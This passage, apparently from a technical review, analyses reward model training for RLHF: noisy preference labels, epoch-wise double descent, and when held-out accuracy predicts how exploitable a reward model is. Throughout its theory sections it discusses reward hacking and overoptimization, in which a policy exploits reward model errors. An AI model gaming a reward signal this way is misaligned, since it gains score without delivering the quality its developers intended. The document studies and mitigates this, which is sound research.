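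The share of labels that look wrong also varies between whole datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five preference datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, including 39.0% in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness. The tool flags single responses, so a response that won only because its rival was worse may look mislabeled, and the high figures are best read as a sign of ambiguity.

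Label noise concentrated in close pairs could make a second descent less likely. In the two-group model of the previous section, error falls late in training because the slow features carry useful signal and little noise. If subtle, slowly learned features decide close pairs, and close pairs have the noisiest labels, then the slow features carry much of the noise. Stephenson and Lee had to assume the opposite to get a second descent in their linear model. No one appears to have checked which is true of preference data.

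### How noisy test labels hide the curve

Suppose a reward model orders a share a of held-out pairs correctly, and each test label is wrong with probability q regardless of what the model predicts. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = (1 − q)a + q(1 − a) = q + (1 − 2q)a

With q = 0.25, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and measured accuracy changes by half as much as true accuracy. A true accuracy that goes from 80% down to 74% and back up to 82% would be measured as 65%, 62% and 66%.

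Label noise shrinks the bump but not the sampling error. When two checkpoints are tested on the same N pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(d/N), where d is the share of pairs that they order differently, which label noise doesn't change. If d is 0.15, a true difference of two percentage points reaches two standard errors with 1,500 pairs if the labels are clean, and with 6,000 pairs if q = 0.25.

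If the flip rate varies, the formula applies separately to each group of pairs with the same rate. In measured accuracy, a bump among close pairs with q = 0.45 shrinks to a tenth of its true size, while a bump among clear pairs with q = 0.05 keeps nine tenths. A flat curve of measured accuracy is therefore weak evidence that true accuracy on the close pairs stayed flat. Testing only on clear preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does, gives more reliable labels but excludes the close pairs.

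Collecting more judgments per test pair makes the measured bump shrink less. With q = 0.25, the majority of three independent judgments is wrong 15.6% of the time, so the bump keeps 69% of its size, compared with 50% for a single judgment. Majority voting reduces the noise from random flips, but where people differ in taste, it only decides whose taste counts as the true ordering. Experiments with a gold reward model avoid both problems because the gold model can label the test pairs without noise, even if the training labels are noisy.

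### Loss, accuracy and the scale of the scores

Held-out loss has a different weakness. When a reward model orders every training pair as labeled, statisticians call the training set separable. Multiplying all the model's scores by a number greater than one then lowers the loss on every training pair. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training can keep widening the score gaps without limit.

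*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows where this leads for linear models. The result applies to a reward model with a linear score, because Bradley-Terry training is then logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The weights grow without limit, while their direction slowly approaches the one that maximizes the smallest score gap between preferred and rejected responses in the training set, for weights of a given size. Only the direction affects how the model orders pairs, and that ordering can keep improving after training error reaches zero, even while validation loss rises. But if some training labels are wrong, the final direction fits those too, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

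A simple example shows how much loss can change while accuracy stays the same. A reward model orders 80% of held-out pairs as the labels do, with a score gap of log 4, or about 1.39, on every pair. It therefore gives its preferred response a probability of 0.8 in each pair, which matches its accuracy. The table shows the effect of scaling up all its scores by the same factor.

| Scores multiplied by | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Best-of-n choice | Equivalent KL coefficient |
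|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 | Unchanged | β |
| 2 | 80% | 0.62 | Unchanged | β/2 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.11 | Unchanged | β/4 |

When the scores are four times their original scale, the loss is well above the 0.69 expected from random guessing, even though the model still orders every pair the same way. If the scores later shrink, for example under weight decay, the loss can fall again. The loss can therefore show double descent while accuracy stays constant.

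Best-of-n sampling depends only on which response scores highest, so it is unaffected by scale. Reinforcement learning does depend on scale. The policy that maximizes the score minus β times the KL distance has a known form, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give as

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Doubling the reward r has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient β. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring one ends up with probability 0.73. Doubling r raises that probability to 0.88 and increases the KL distance from the starting policy from 0.11 to 0.33 nats.

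If a developer tests early and late checkpoints with the same KL coefficient, the late one may therefore push the policy further from the reference policy because its scores are larger. It would look easier to exploit even if both checkpoints ranked all responses identically. Comparing policies at equal KL distance removes this effect. Dividing each checkpoint's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses only partly removes it, because real training widens some score gaps more than others.

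Conflicting labels on the same pair limit how far the reward gap can grow. If three of four annotators prefer one response and the training set keeps all four labels, the loss on that pair is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.75, which is a gap of 1.10. Keeping only the majority label removes the limit. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on all labels instead of majority labels, the average predicted probability on high-agreement pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67 in MultiPref and from 0.75 to 0.72 in HelpSteer2. The models still favored one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

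A penalty can have the same effect. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) adds a term that pulls the predicted preference towards an uninformative prior. With a uniform prior and penalty weight λ, the paper's formula gives an optimal gap of log(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 for λ = 1 and 2.40 for λ = 0.1. Loss and accuracy should diverge less in a reward model trained this way.

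### Overfitting from rare comparisons

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) offers a theory of overfitting and overoptimization that is specific to preference data. It treats each response as an arm of a slot machine with its own score, so nothing learned about one arm carries over to another. In the paper's example, the true reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arms 2 and 3. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once.

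The thousand comparisons fix the gap between arms 1 and 2 quite precisely, but a single comparison can't do this for arm 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73, and training to convergence then puts arm 1 infinitely far above arm 3, although the true gap is 1. If arm 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, its score goes to infinity, and a policy that maximizes the learned score always picks arm 3 and gets zero reward.

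Their overfitting theorem generalizes the example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-arm problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. Each comparison in this problem has a 1/n chance of involving the rare pair. The pair therefore appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and the worse arm wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Multiplying these probabilities gives the 0.09 bound. In the same cases, the policy loses the entire available reward of 1.

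The theorem describes training that has fully converged, which takes far longer than a couple of epochs. With n = 1,000, a wrong gap of 10 on the rare pair adds less than 0.01 to the expected loss, and the gap grows only with the logarithm of training time, so one rare comparison can't explain a visible rise in loss. But in real preference data, responses are seldom compared more than once, so many small errors of this kind add up. The policy also gets worse much sooner than the loss does, because a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm will choose arm 3 over arm 1 even if its score is only slightly higher.

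The slot-machine model gives no reason to expect a second descent. It learns the frequent pair quickly and with little noise, and the rare pair slowly and with a lot of noise. A second descent would require it to learn the noisier pair quickly and the less noisy pair slowly. The model also leaves out the features that responses share in a real network, which could let evidence from other comparisons eventually correct a mistake about a rare response.

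A short training run can work well because, if all scores start equal, one gradient step moves each arm's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Arm 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and loses about 269, a net of 462. Arm 3 can reach a net of at most one, so arm 1 ranks first even if it lost the single comparison with arm 3. But the same step can rank arms wrongly because it favors those that appear in more comparisons. An arm that wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons has a net of 200, while one that wins 95% of 100 has a net of only 90.

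The smoothing algorithm tries to keep this caution about rare pairs while training for longer. Each label y starts at 1 for the preferred response. After every epoch, the algorithm moves it towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − γ)y + γσ(r(a) − r(a′))

For a frequent pair, the scores reach roughly the right gap before the label has moved much. For a rare pair, the scores hardly move, so the model keeps predicting about one half and the label drifts there too, leaving the pair with almost no influence. This outcome depends on the step sizes and on stopping in time, because Zhu and colleagues prove that the algorithm erases all score differences if it runs to convergence. A variant whose solutions include the true scores overfitted and did worse in their preliminary tests.

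The experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, all built from fine-tuned language models. A 6-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model labeled pairs from HH-RLHF with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels contained noise. Under standard training, test loss began to rise after one to two epochs. Test accuracy fell as well, so growth in the scale of the scores doesn't fully explain the rise in loss. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, accuracy hardly fell. With smoothing, test loss kept falling until it leveled off.

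Some of that smoothness comes from the procedure, which restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, so any rise and recovery between epochs would be hard to see. With γ set to 0.7, a label of 1 on a pair with a predicted probability of 0.6 dropped to 0.72 after one epoch, so the later epochs trained the model largely on its own early predictions.

Zhu and colleagues then optimized policies with PPO. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps when policies were trained against the standard reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one. The policies also differed clearly on the summaries, even though the reward models had similar accuracy there. This is evidence that training on softer labels can reduce overoptimization, but the design limits what we can conclude about checkpoints in two ways. The researchers used only the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation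 loss from each method, so no policy was trained against a late, overfitted reward model. They also used the same KL coefficient for both reward models. Softer labels tend to produce smaller scores, so the smoothed model may have done better partly because it pushed the policy less hard.

### Later work on noisy preferences

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly replaces a single flip rate with one that varies by example. Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip probability ε. If p is the probability that people truly prefer the response labeled as better, the probability of seeing that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). They estimate ε from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the scores. When the estimate exceeds one half, training pushes the model away from the recorded label and towards the opposite one, which corrects flipped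 labels but adds errors when the estimate is wrong.

Pan and colleagues instead match the model's predictions to only part of the data, which lets training ignore labels that conflict with those of similar examples. The same group's later paper, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds a small set of trusted labels, because the noise rate of each example generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. In one of their examples, the request is to move a meeting to 10 AM, and a reply that moves it to 2 PM is plainly worse. People can reasonably disagree, however, about whether a practical reply is better than a sympathetic one.

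*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. Without any assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound shrinks with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. As preferences become clearer, the bound approaches direct proportion to the squared error, so the same improvement in the scores produces a larger improvement in the chosen responses.

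All the correction methods are designed to stop a reward model from fitting wrong labels. If they succeed, they should flatten the first rise in error and leave little for a second descent to undo. They are an alternative to long training, but they don't test whether long training would have worked.

### Pretrained models and low-rank fine-tuning

The classic double descent experiments trained networks from random weights. Reward models start from a pretrained language model, which could make a second descent less likely. If pretraining has already supplied the features that a new network would learn slowly, there is less left to improve late in training. This is conjecture, and there is a plausible counterargument. Features for judging tone may be ready to use, while features for checking an argument may need many more updates, so the reward model would still learn some features much more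 slowly than others.

Pretraining might also let a network store wrong labels as exceptions without damaging what it has already learned. Something similar happened in *Reason to Rote* (2025), where models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers first predicted the correct answers even for the corrupted examples, then memorized the wrong ones, and still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. But in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks' accuracy on clean test labels peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and declined as they memorized. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), some of the deeper image classifiers reached their lowest test error only after memorizing every label. Whether memorization does harm evidently depends on the network and the task. Zhu and colleagues' reward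 models were pretrained and still lost accuracy on HH-RLHF, so pretraining doesn't reliably prevent the first rise in error.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restriction might keep a reward model from fitting wrong labels at all, in which case its error would fall and level off. It might also leave just enough capacity to fit them badly, so that error rises and stays high, as it did in the medium-sized networks of Nakkiran and colleagues. Or it might change little, since corrections to 128 such matrices still contain about 17 million trainable numbers, many more than the number of comparisons in most preference datasets. The parameter count alone can't tell us which of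 these will happen, because what a training run can fit also depends on its step size and length.

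## Theory: when exploitability follows accuracy and when it does not

A late rise in held-out accuracy is useful to a developer only if it also makes the reward model's scores harder to exploit. It must do so in one idealized case, where rewards are normally distributed and the policy's responses resemble the held-out ones, because accuracy then completely determines exploitability. If either assumption is relaxed, accuracy can rise without the scores becoming harder to exploit.

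### When the two curves must agree

Suppose that, across a policy's responses to one prompt, the true reward and the learned score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. For two random responses, the differences in true reward and in score have the same correlation. The reward model orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

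The policy with the highest average score at a given KL distance D reweights responses by exp(score/β), as in the previous section. When scores are normally distributed, this moves their average and leaves their spread unchanged. A move of m standard deviations costs m²/2 nats, so the score rises by √(2D) standard deviations. The true reward rises by ρ times as many of its own standard deviations:

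gain in true reward = ρσ√(2D)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Optimizing the true reward directly would gain σ√(2D), so exploitability is (1 − ρ)σ√(2D). Best-of-n sampling also loses a fraction 1 − ρ of the gain it would make with a perfect reward model, though that gain is slightly smaller. For n = 16 it is 1.77σ, compared with 1.92σ for the best policy at the same KL distance.

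| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 69% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 19% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5% |

Any double descent in accuracy therefore appears in exploitability at the same epochs. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 74% and then rises to 82%, the share of the gain lost rises from 19% to 32% and then falls to 16%. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 90%, so the share lost is 5%, not the 41% that a true accuracy of 70% would give.

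Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the special case in which the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise. They asked what fraction of each point gained in score is true reward. The fraction is ρ², which is 65% at an accuracy of 80% and 35% at 70%. They computed the relation between this fraction and accuracy numerically, but the arcsine formula gives it exactly. Some of the reward models in their experiments were far from the predicted curve.

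The formula also applies to the direction of reinforcement learning updates. Some algorithms raise the probability of a response if it scores above the average for its prompt and lower it otherwise. Under joint normality, the chance that this direction is right equals the pairwise accuracy, so a reward model with 80% accuracy pushes a fifth of responses in the wrong direction. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that such wrong updates are a frequent cause of reward hacking (the exploitation of reward errors). Their method gives less weight to responses whose update would reverse direction after a small change to the reward model's final layer.

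As with independent noise, true reward in this model never falls while ρ is positive, so the model can't explain overoptimization.

### The same accuracy with different losses

Average accuracy can hide differences in exploitability between reward models, even when every prompt fits the normal model. A reward model with 75% accuracy on every prompt has ρ = 0.71 and loses 29% of the possible gain. One that is perfect on half the prompts and random on the other half also has 75% accuracy, but it loses 50% if σ is the same for all prompts. If a reward model improved on some prompts and got worse on others during training, its exploitability could therefore change while its average accuracy stayed constant.

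It also matters which responses the reward model misranks. Suppose it always scores the better half of responses above the worse half, but orders the responses within one of the halves at random. A quarter of all pairs have both responses in that half, and the model gets half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. If the worse half is the random one, best-of-16 almost always finds the best response, failing only when all 16 draws come from the worse half, which happens for one prompt in 65,536 on average.

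If the reward model ranks the better half of responses at random, best-of-16 picks an arbitrary response from that half. With normally distributed true rewards, the average gain is 0.80σ instead of 1.77σ, a loss of 55%. The joint normal model predicts a loss of 8% at the same accuracy. A temporary fall in accuracy could therefore be harmless or greatly reduce the gain, depending on which responses the reward model misranks.

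### Errors that grow in the policy's own samples

The policy's responses can differ from those in the held-out pairs even before optimization, if another model wrote the responses being compared. Optimization increases the difference. Features that hardly vary in the comparisons can then vary a lot in the responses that the reward model scores.

Adding a third group of features to the invented two-group example from the earlier theory section can illustrate this. The fast and slow groups stay the same, and the third group has no signal (B = 0), V = 0.05 and s = 0.001. Its features might be unusual formatting or repeated phrases that don't affect quality. Their variance is 100 times as large in the policy's samples, so the errors they cause count 100 times as much there. The example still uses a linear model and squared loss, not the Bradley-Terry loss, so its numbers aren't predictions for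 real reward models.

| Time t | Test error | Error on policy samples | Held-out accuracy | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 74.4% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 74.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 80.4% | 19% |
| 500 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 82.1% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 81.6% | 55% |

The last two columns come from the formulas for jointly normal rewards. Accuracy is calculated with ρ measured on the test set, and the gain with ρ measured on the policy's samples.

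From t = 500 to t = 5,000, test error rises only from 0.56 to 0.60 and accuracy falls by half a point, changes that a developer could easily mistake for sampling error. Over the same period, the error on policy samples quadruples and the share of the gain lost doubles. By about t = 530, the reward model's squared error on policy samples is higher than if it gave every response the same score. It still ranks responses better than chance, so optimization continues to help, but much less than it could.

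The best checkpoint for the policy comes well before the most accurate one. Exploitability is lowest at about t = 140, when accuracy is still rising. A developer would gain by waiting for the second descent in test error, but would lose most of that benefit by continuing to train because the error looked flat.

The bump in squared error at t = 5 doesn't appear in accuracy. All the fast features learn at the same speed, so overfitting changes the scale of their combined score but not how it ranks responses. Accuracy would dip only if features that contain mostly noise temporarily gained weight relative to useful ones, for example by learning at an intermediate speed.

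More training comparisons would help in this example because each V is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyzes a mismatch that remains even with unlimited data. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the weights that best fit the starting policy's responses generally differ from those that best fit the optimized policy's responses. More data and longer training then bring the model closer to the best fit for the starting policy. Held-out accuracy can level off at its highest value while the model still scores the optimized policy's responses wrongly.

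Their remedy is to retrain the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons whose two responses the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight is the product of two probability ratios, one for each response. Under best-of-n sampling, a single ratio can reach n, so the weight of a pair can reach n², which is 256 for n = 16 and a million for n = 1,000. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ordinary comparisons therefore contain little information about a heavily optimized policy, even after reweighting.

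*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies the same mismatch in a two-layer network. The inputs are normally distributed, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction. The network first learns that direction and then fits the reward along it. A lower β lets the policy gain more but also magnifies errors where scores are high, so only some values of β are safe for a given quality of fit. The safe range shrinks when an imperfect earlier reward model is used to weight the training samples. These results assume training on noisy numerical scores instead of comparisons, but they suggest that two checkpoints may tolerate different amounts of optimization.

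### Low error without low regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a fixed data distribution that covers every possible response, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This worst-case result shows that such reward models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

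Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores higher than all the others, and the reward model orders every other pair correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.98%. Best-of-16 sampling would select a worthless response on 0.16% of prompts, best-of-1,000 on 9.5% and best-of-10,000 on 63%. A policy that always produced such responses would have a KL distance of 9.2 nats, which is within the range of the largest best-of-n runs by Gao and colleagues. If training introduced this error at one epoch and removed it at a later one, exploitability at large n would rise and fall sharply, and no practical accuracy test would detect it.

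For light optimization, low error offers some protection. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting policy's responses, ignoring any constant added to all scores for a prompt. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds how unevenly best-of-n sampling can reweight responses. Combining one of these bounds with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

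exploitability ≤ 2εn/√(2n − 1)

The limit is 5.7ε for n = 16 and 45ε for n = 1,000. At small n, a checkpoint with a lower squared error therefore has a better guarantee, though its actual exploitability may not be lower. At large n the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The reassuring half of Fluri and colleagues' result is similarly weak for language models, because no practical dataset covers all possible responses well.

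Comparisons between the optimized policy's own responses would make many of these errors visible. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved this for sharp peaks in the score. Suppose the true reward of two similar responses can differ by at most a, but their learned scores differ by more than K, with K larger than a. If such pairs make up a share P of the policy's samples, the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

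2(σ(K) − σ(a))² P

where σ is now the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry loss. With K = 3 and a = 0.5, the minimum excess is 0.22P. That is a barely noticeable 0.002 if such pairs are 1% of the starting policy's samples, but 0.11 if optimization raises their share to 50%. The theorem assumes a meaningful distance between responses, which is hard to define for text, and it doesn't detect errors that affect a whole region of similar responses equally.

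A reward model that fits the preference data perfectly can still be exploited if people's comparisons measure something other than the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a three-state example in which the preference data reflects each state's long-run value, including the rewards it leads to later. A reward model that minimizes the preference loss learns this long-run value. A policy that maximizes the learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, although the best policy earns a positive average. The example involves a sequence of rewarded steps, so it doesn't directly apply to a language model that receives one score for a complete response.

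### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model might also make occasional, enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can limit the damage, treating the score as true reward plus error. The answer depends on whether the distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. The paper proves that if errors make the score heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores at a KL distance close to zero with almost no gain in true reward.

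For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its responses are as good as before, so the true reward hardly changes. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but reinforcement learning may never find responses this rare.

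The result needs further assumptions for methods that select high-scoring responses. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails than it does, the average true reward of the selected responses eventually returns to its starting level as the score threshold rises. Best-of-n sampling at large n should behave similarly. If the errors are independent with light enough tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

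Under strong optimization, a reward model's exploitability depends mostly on its rare errors, rather than on the typical errors that determine its accuracy. The model could therefore learn to order more pairs correctly during training while its rare errors grew. The Bradley-Terry loss would do little to prevent this, since few of the responses with these errors appear in the training comparisons.

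Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. The result for Starling on random text was less clear. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only about two points above the average, and producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

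This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimization, but it comes from two finished models and a limited search, so it doesn't show how the tails change between checkpoints. Strictly speaking, responses of limited length can't have heavy-tailed scores, because there are only finitely many possible responses. The theory can still describe them approximately if the largest scores are extreme enough.

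Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimization when they depend on the quality of the response. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every quality level, but when the selection threshold rises from 1 to 4, the average true reward of the selected responses falls from 0.74 to 0.32, because very high scores come mostly from ordinary responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues consider this kind of dependence the most likely explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

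### Possible shapes of the two curves

These mechanisms allow several combinations of curves as reward model training continues, with the amount of optimization held fixed.

| Held-out accuracy | Exploitability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, falls, rises | Falls, rises, falls at the same epochs | Rewards are close to jointly normal, and the policy's samples resemble the held-out pairs |
| Rises, falls, rises | Falls throughout | The temporary errors affect poor responses that the policy rarely selects |
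| Rises, falls, rises | Falls, then rises for good | Useful features restore accuracy while errors grow on responses that are common only in the policy's samples |
| Rises, then levels off | Falls, then rises for good | The model keeps fitting noise in features that matter little on held-out pairs |
| Rises, then levels off | Falls, rises, falls | The model learns to overrate some rare responses and later corrects this |
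| Rises, then falls for good | Falls, then levels off | The lasting errors affect only poor responses |

The three-group example matches the fourth combination, except that its accuracy falls by half a point. The fifth would be the hardest to notice because exploitability would change without any sign of it in accuracy. It can occur only if later training corrects errors on rare responses, perhaps because those responses share features with more common ones.

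One training run can show different combinations at different amounts of optimization. The example with one worthless response in 10,000 would show one combination at n = 16 and another at n = 10,000.

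## Experiments: when other networks show the second descent

Most of the evidence on very long training comes from networks other than reward models, mainly image classifiers but also some language models, image generators and networks for particle physics. Image classifiers show a second descent fairly reliably when at least a tenth of their training labels are wrong, the network is large enough to fit every label, and training lasts for thousands of epochs. The effect is rare when the labels are clean.

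Nearly all of these experiments measured ordinary test error, which corresponds to a reward model's held-out accuracy. Experiments on image generators and adversarial attacks also measured something closer to exploitability, which changed differently from test error.

### Image classifiers with wrong labels

Nakkiran and colleagues used ResNet-18, a simpler five-layer convolutional network, and a six-layer transformer for translation. The image networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The researchers added noise by replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones before training, so a mislabeled image kept the same wrong label in every epoch. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, most of the five-layer networks for 500,000 updates (about 1,300 epochs), and the transformers for 80,000 updates.

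| Network and data | Wrong labels added | Peak by model size | Epoch-wise double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | No | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | None | No | No |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
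| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
| Transformer, translation | None | Yes | No |

(The five-layer rows are for stochastic gradient descent. With the Adam optimizer, the five-layer network showed a peak by model size on clean CIFAR-10 labels too.)

None of the settings without added noise showed a second descent over training time, even where error peaked at some model size. The transformers are the closest in design to reward models, but their negative result is weak evidence about reward models. They had no wrong labels to fit, and their training used label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less than full confidence.

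The optimizer doesn't seem to matter much. With 20% wrong labels, ResNet-18 showed double descent under three optimizers, each with three step-size schedules. The peak in test error moved with the point at which the network first fit its training set.

Nakkiran and colleagues think the effect depends on how much of the labeling the network can't explain, so wrong labels aren't essential. If someone changed labels by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, the labels would contain no randomness, but the curve should look the same. On this view, differences in taste between annotators could have the same effect.

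Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, repeated the experiment without weight decay, data augmentation or batch normalization, any of which might affect the curve. They trained convolutional networks with base widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, for 4,000 epochs. Epoch-wise double descent appeared at widths of about 15 and above, where networks could fit the whole training set. In narrower networks, test error did not come back down.

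A width of 15 is very small. Nakkiran and colleagues' five-layer network has 1.56 million weights at width 64, and the same design at width 15 would have fewer than 100,000. A reward model with billions of weights is therefore unlikely to be too small to show a second descent.

Another experiment by Gamba and colleagues is relevant to preference data, where some kinds of comparison have much noisier labels than others. They corrupted 80% of the training labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and left the other classes untouched. As networks got wider, test error fell a second time on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones. This is double descent by model size, and the label noise is more extreme than in most preference data, since wrong labels outnumber right ones in the corrupted classes. Still, the result suggests that a reward model's accuracy could recover on clear comparisons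 while staying poor on close ones.

### What changes inside the network

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) used more noise and much longer runs. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and tracked the correctly and wrongly labeled training images separately.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Test loss after the first descent |
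|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | About 14 million | 100,000 | Rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell |
| Five layers | About 9 million | 1,000,000 | Leveled off |
| Three layers | About 4 million | 1,000,000 | Rose, with no second descent |

For the first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only from the correctly labeled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and test loss rose. By the end of training, all three networks fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, so fitting every label isn't enough to produce a second descent. The smaller networks trained for ten times as many epochs, so too little training doesn't explain why they had no second descent.

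Kubo and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks' internal activity. In both the five-layer and seven-layer networks, correctly and wrongly labeled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity similar to that of the correctly labeled images. Kubo and colleagues propose that a large network stores the wrong labels along a separate path, which leaves the general pattern intact. But the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one and still had no second descent, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

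*Two Speeds of Learning* gives a less favorable picture of the recovery. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% or 20% wrong labels and saved 200 checkpoints of each run. With wrong labels, test accuracy dipped and recovered, and the dip was deeper at 20% than at 10%. During the recovery, the wrongly labeled images came to dominate the updates to the network's final layer, so that layer was mostly adjusting to wrong labels.

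The paper attributes this double descent to an artificial training setup, because the effect disappears without the added noise. It draws the same conclusion about a known case of grokking on handwritten digits, which disappears when the network starts from weights of normal size and trains on more examples. This is less reassuring for reward models, because preference data is already noisy and cleaning it is expensive.

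### A second descent without added noise

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* trained a small transformer that resembles a reward model in form. It reads a set of particle tracks and outputs a single number, the momentum of the jet (a narrow spray of particles) that contains them. Training ran for up to 4,000 epochs on 40,000 simulated jets, with squared error and no weight decay.

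In wide networks trained on uncorrupted targets, the test loss fell, rose and fell again as the networks memorized the training set. Epoch-wise double descent therefore doesn't strictly require wrong labels. But the second minimum was no lower than the first, so training past the first minimum would not have helped a developer.

The same paper's collision classifiers showed the effect only with the larger dataset, whose classes were unbalanced. Reward models don't have unequal classes in this sense, since either response in a pair can come first. The nearest equivalent is a dataset with many comparisons of one kind, such as casual chat, and few of another, such as code. No one seems to have tested whether that kind of imbalance produces the effect.

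### Language models on repeated text

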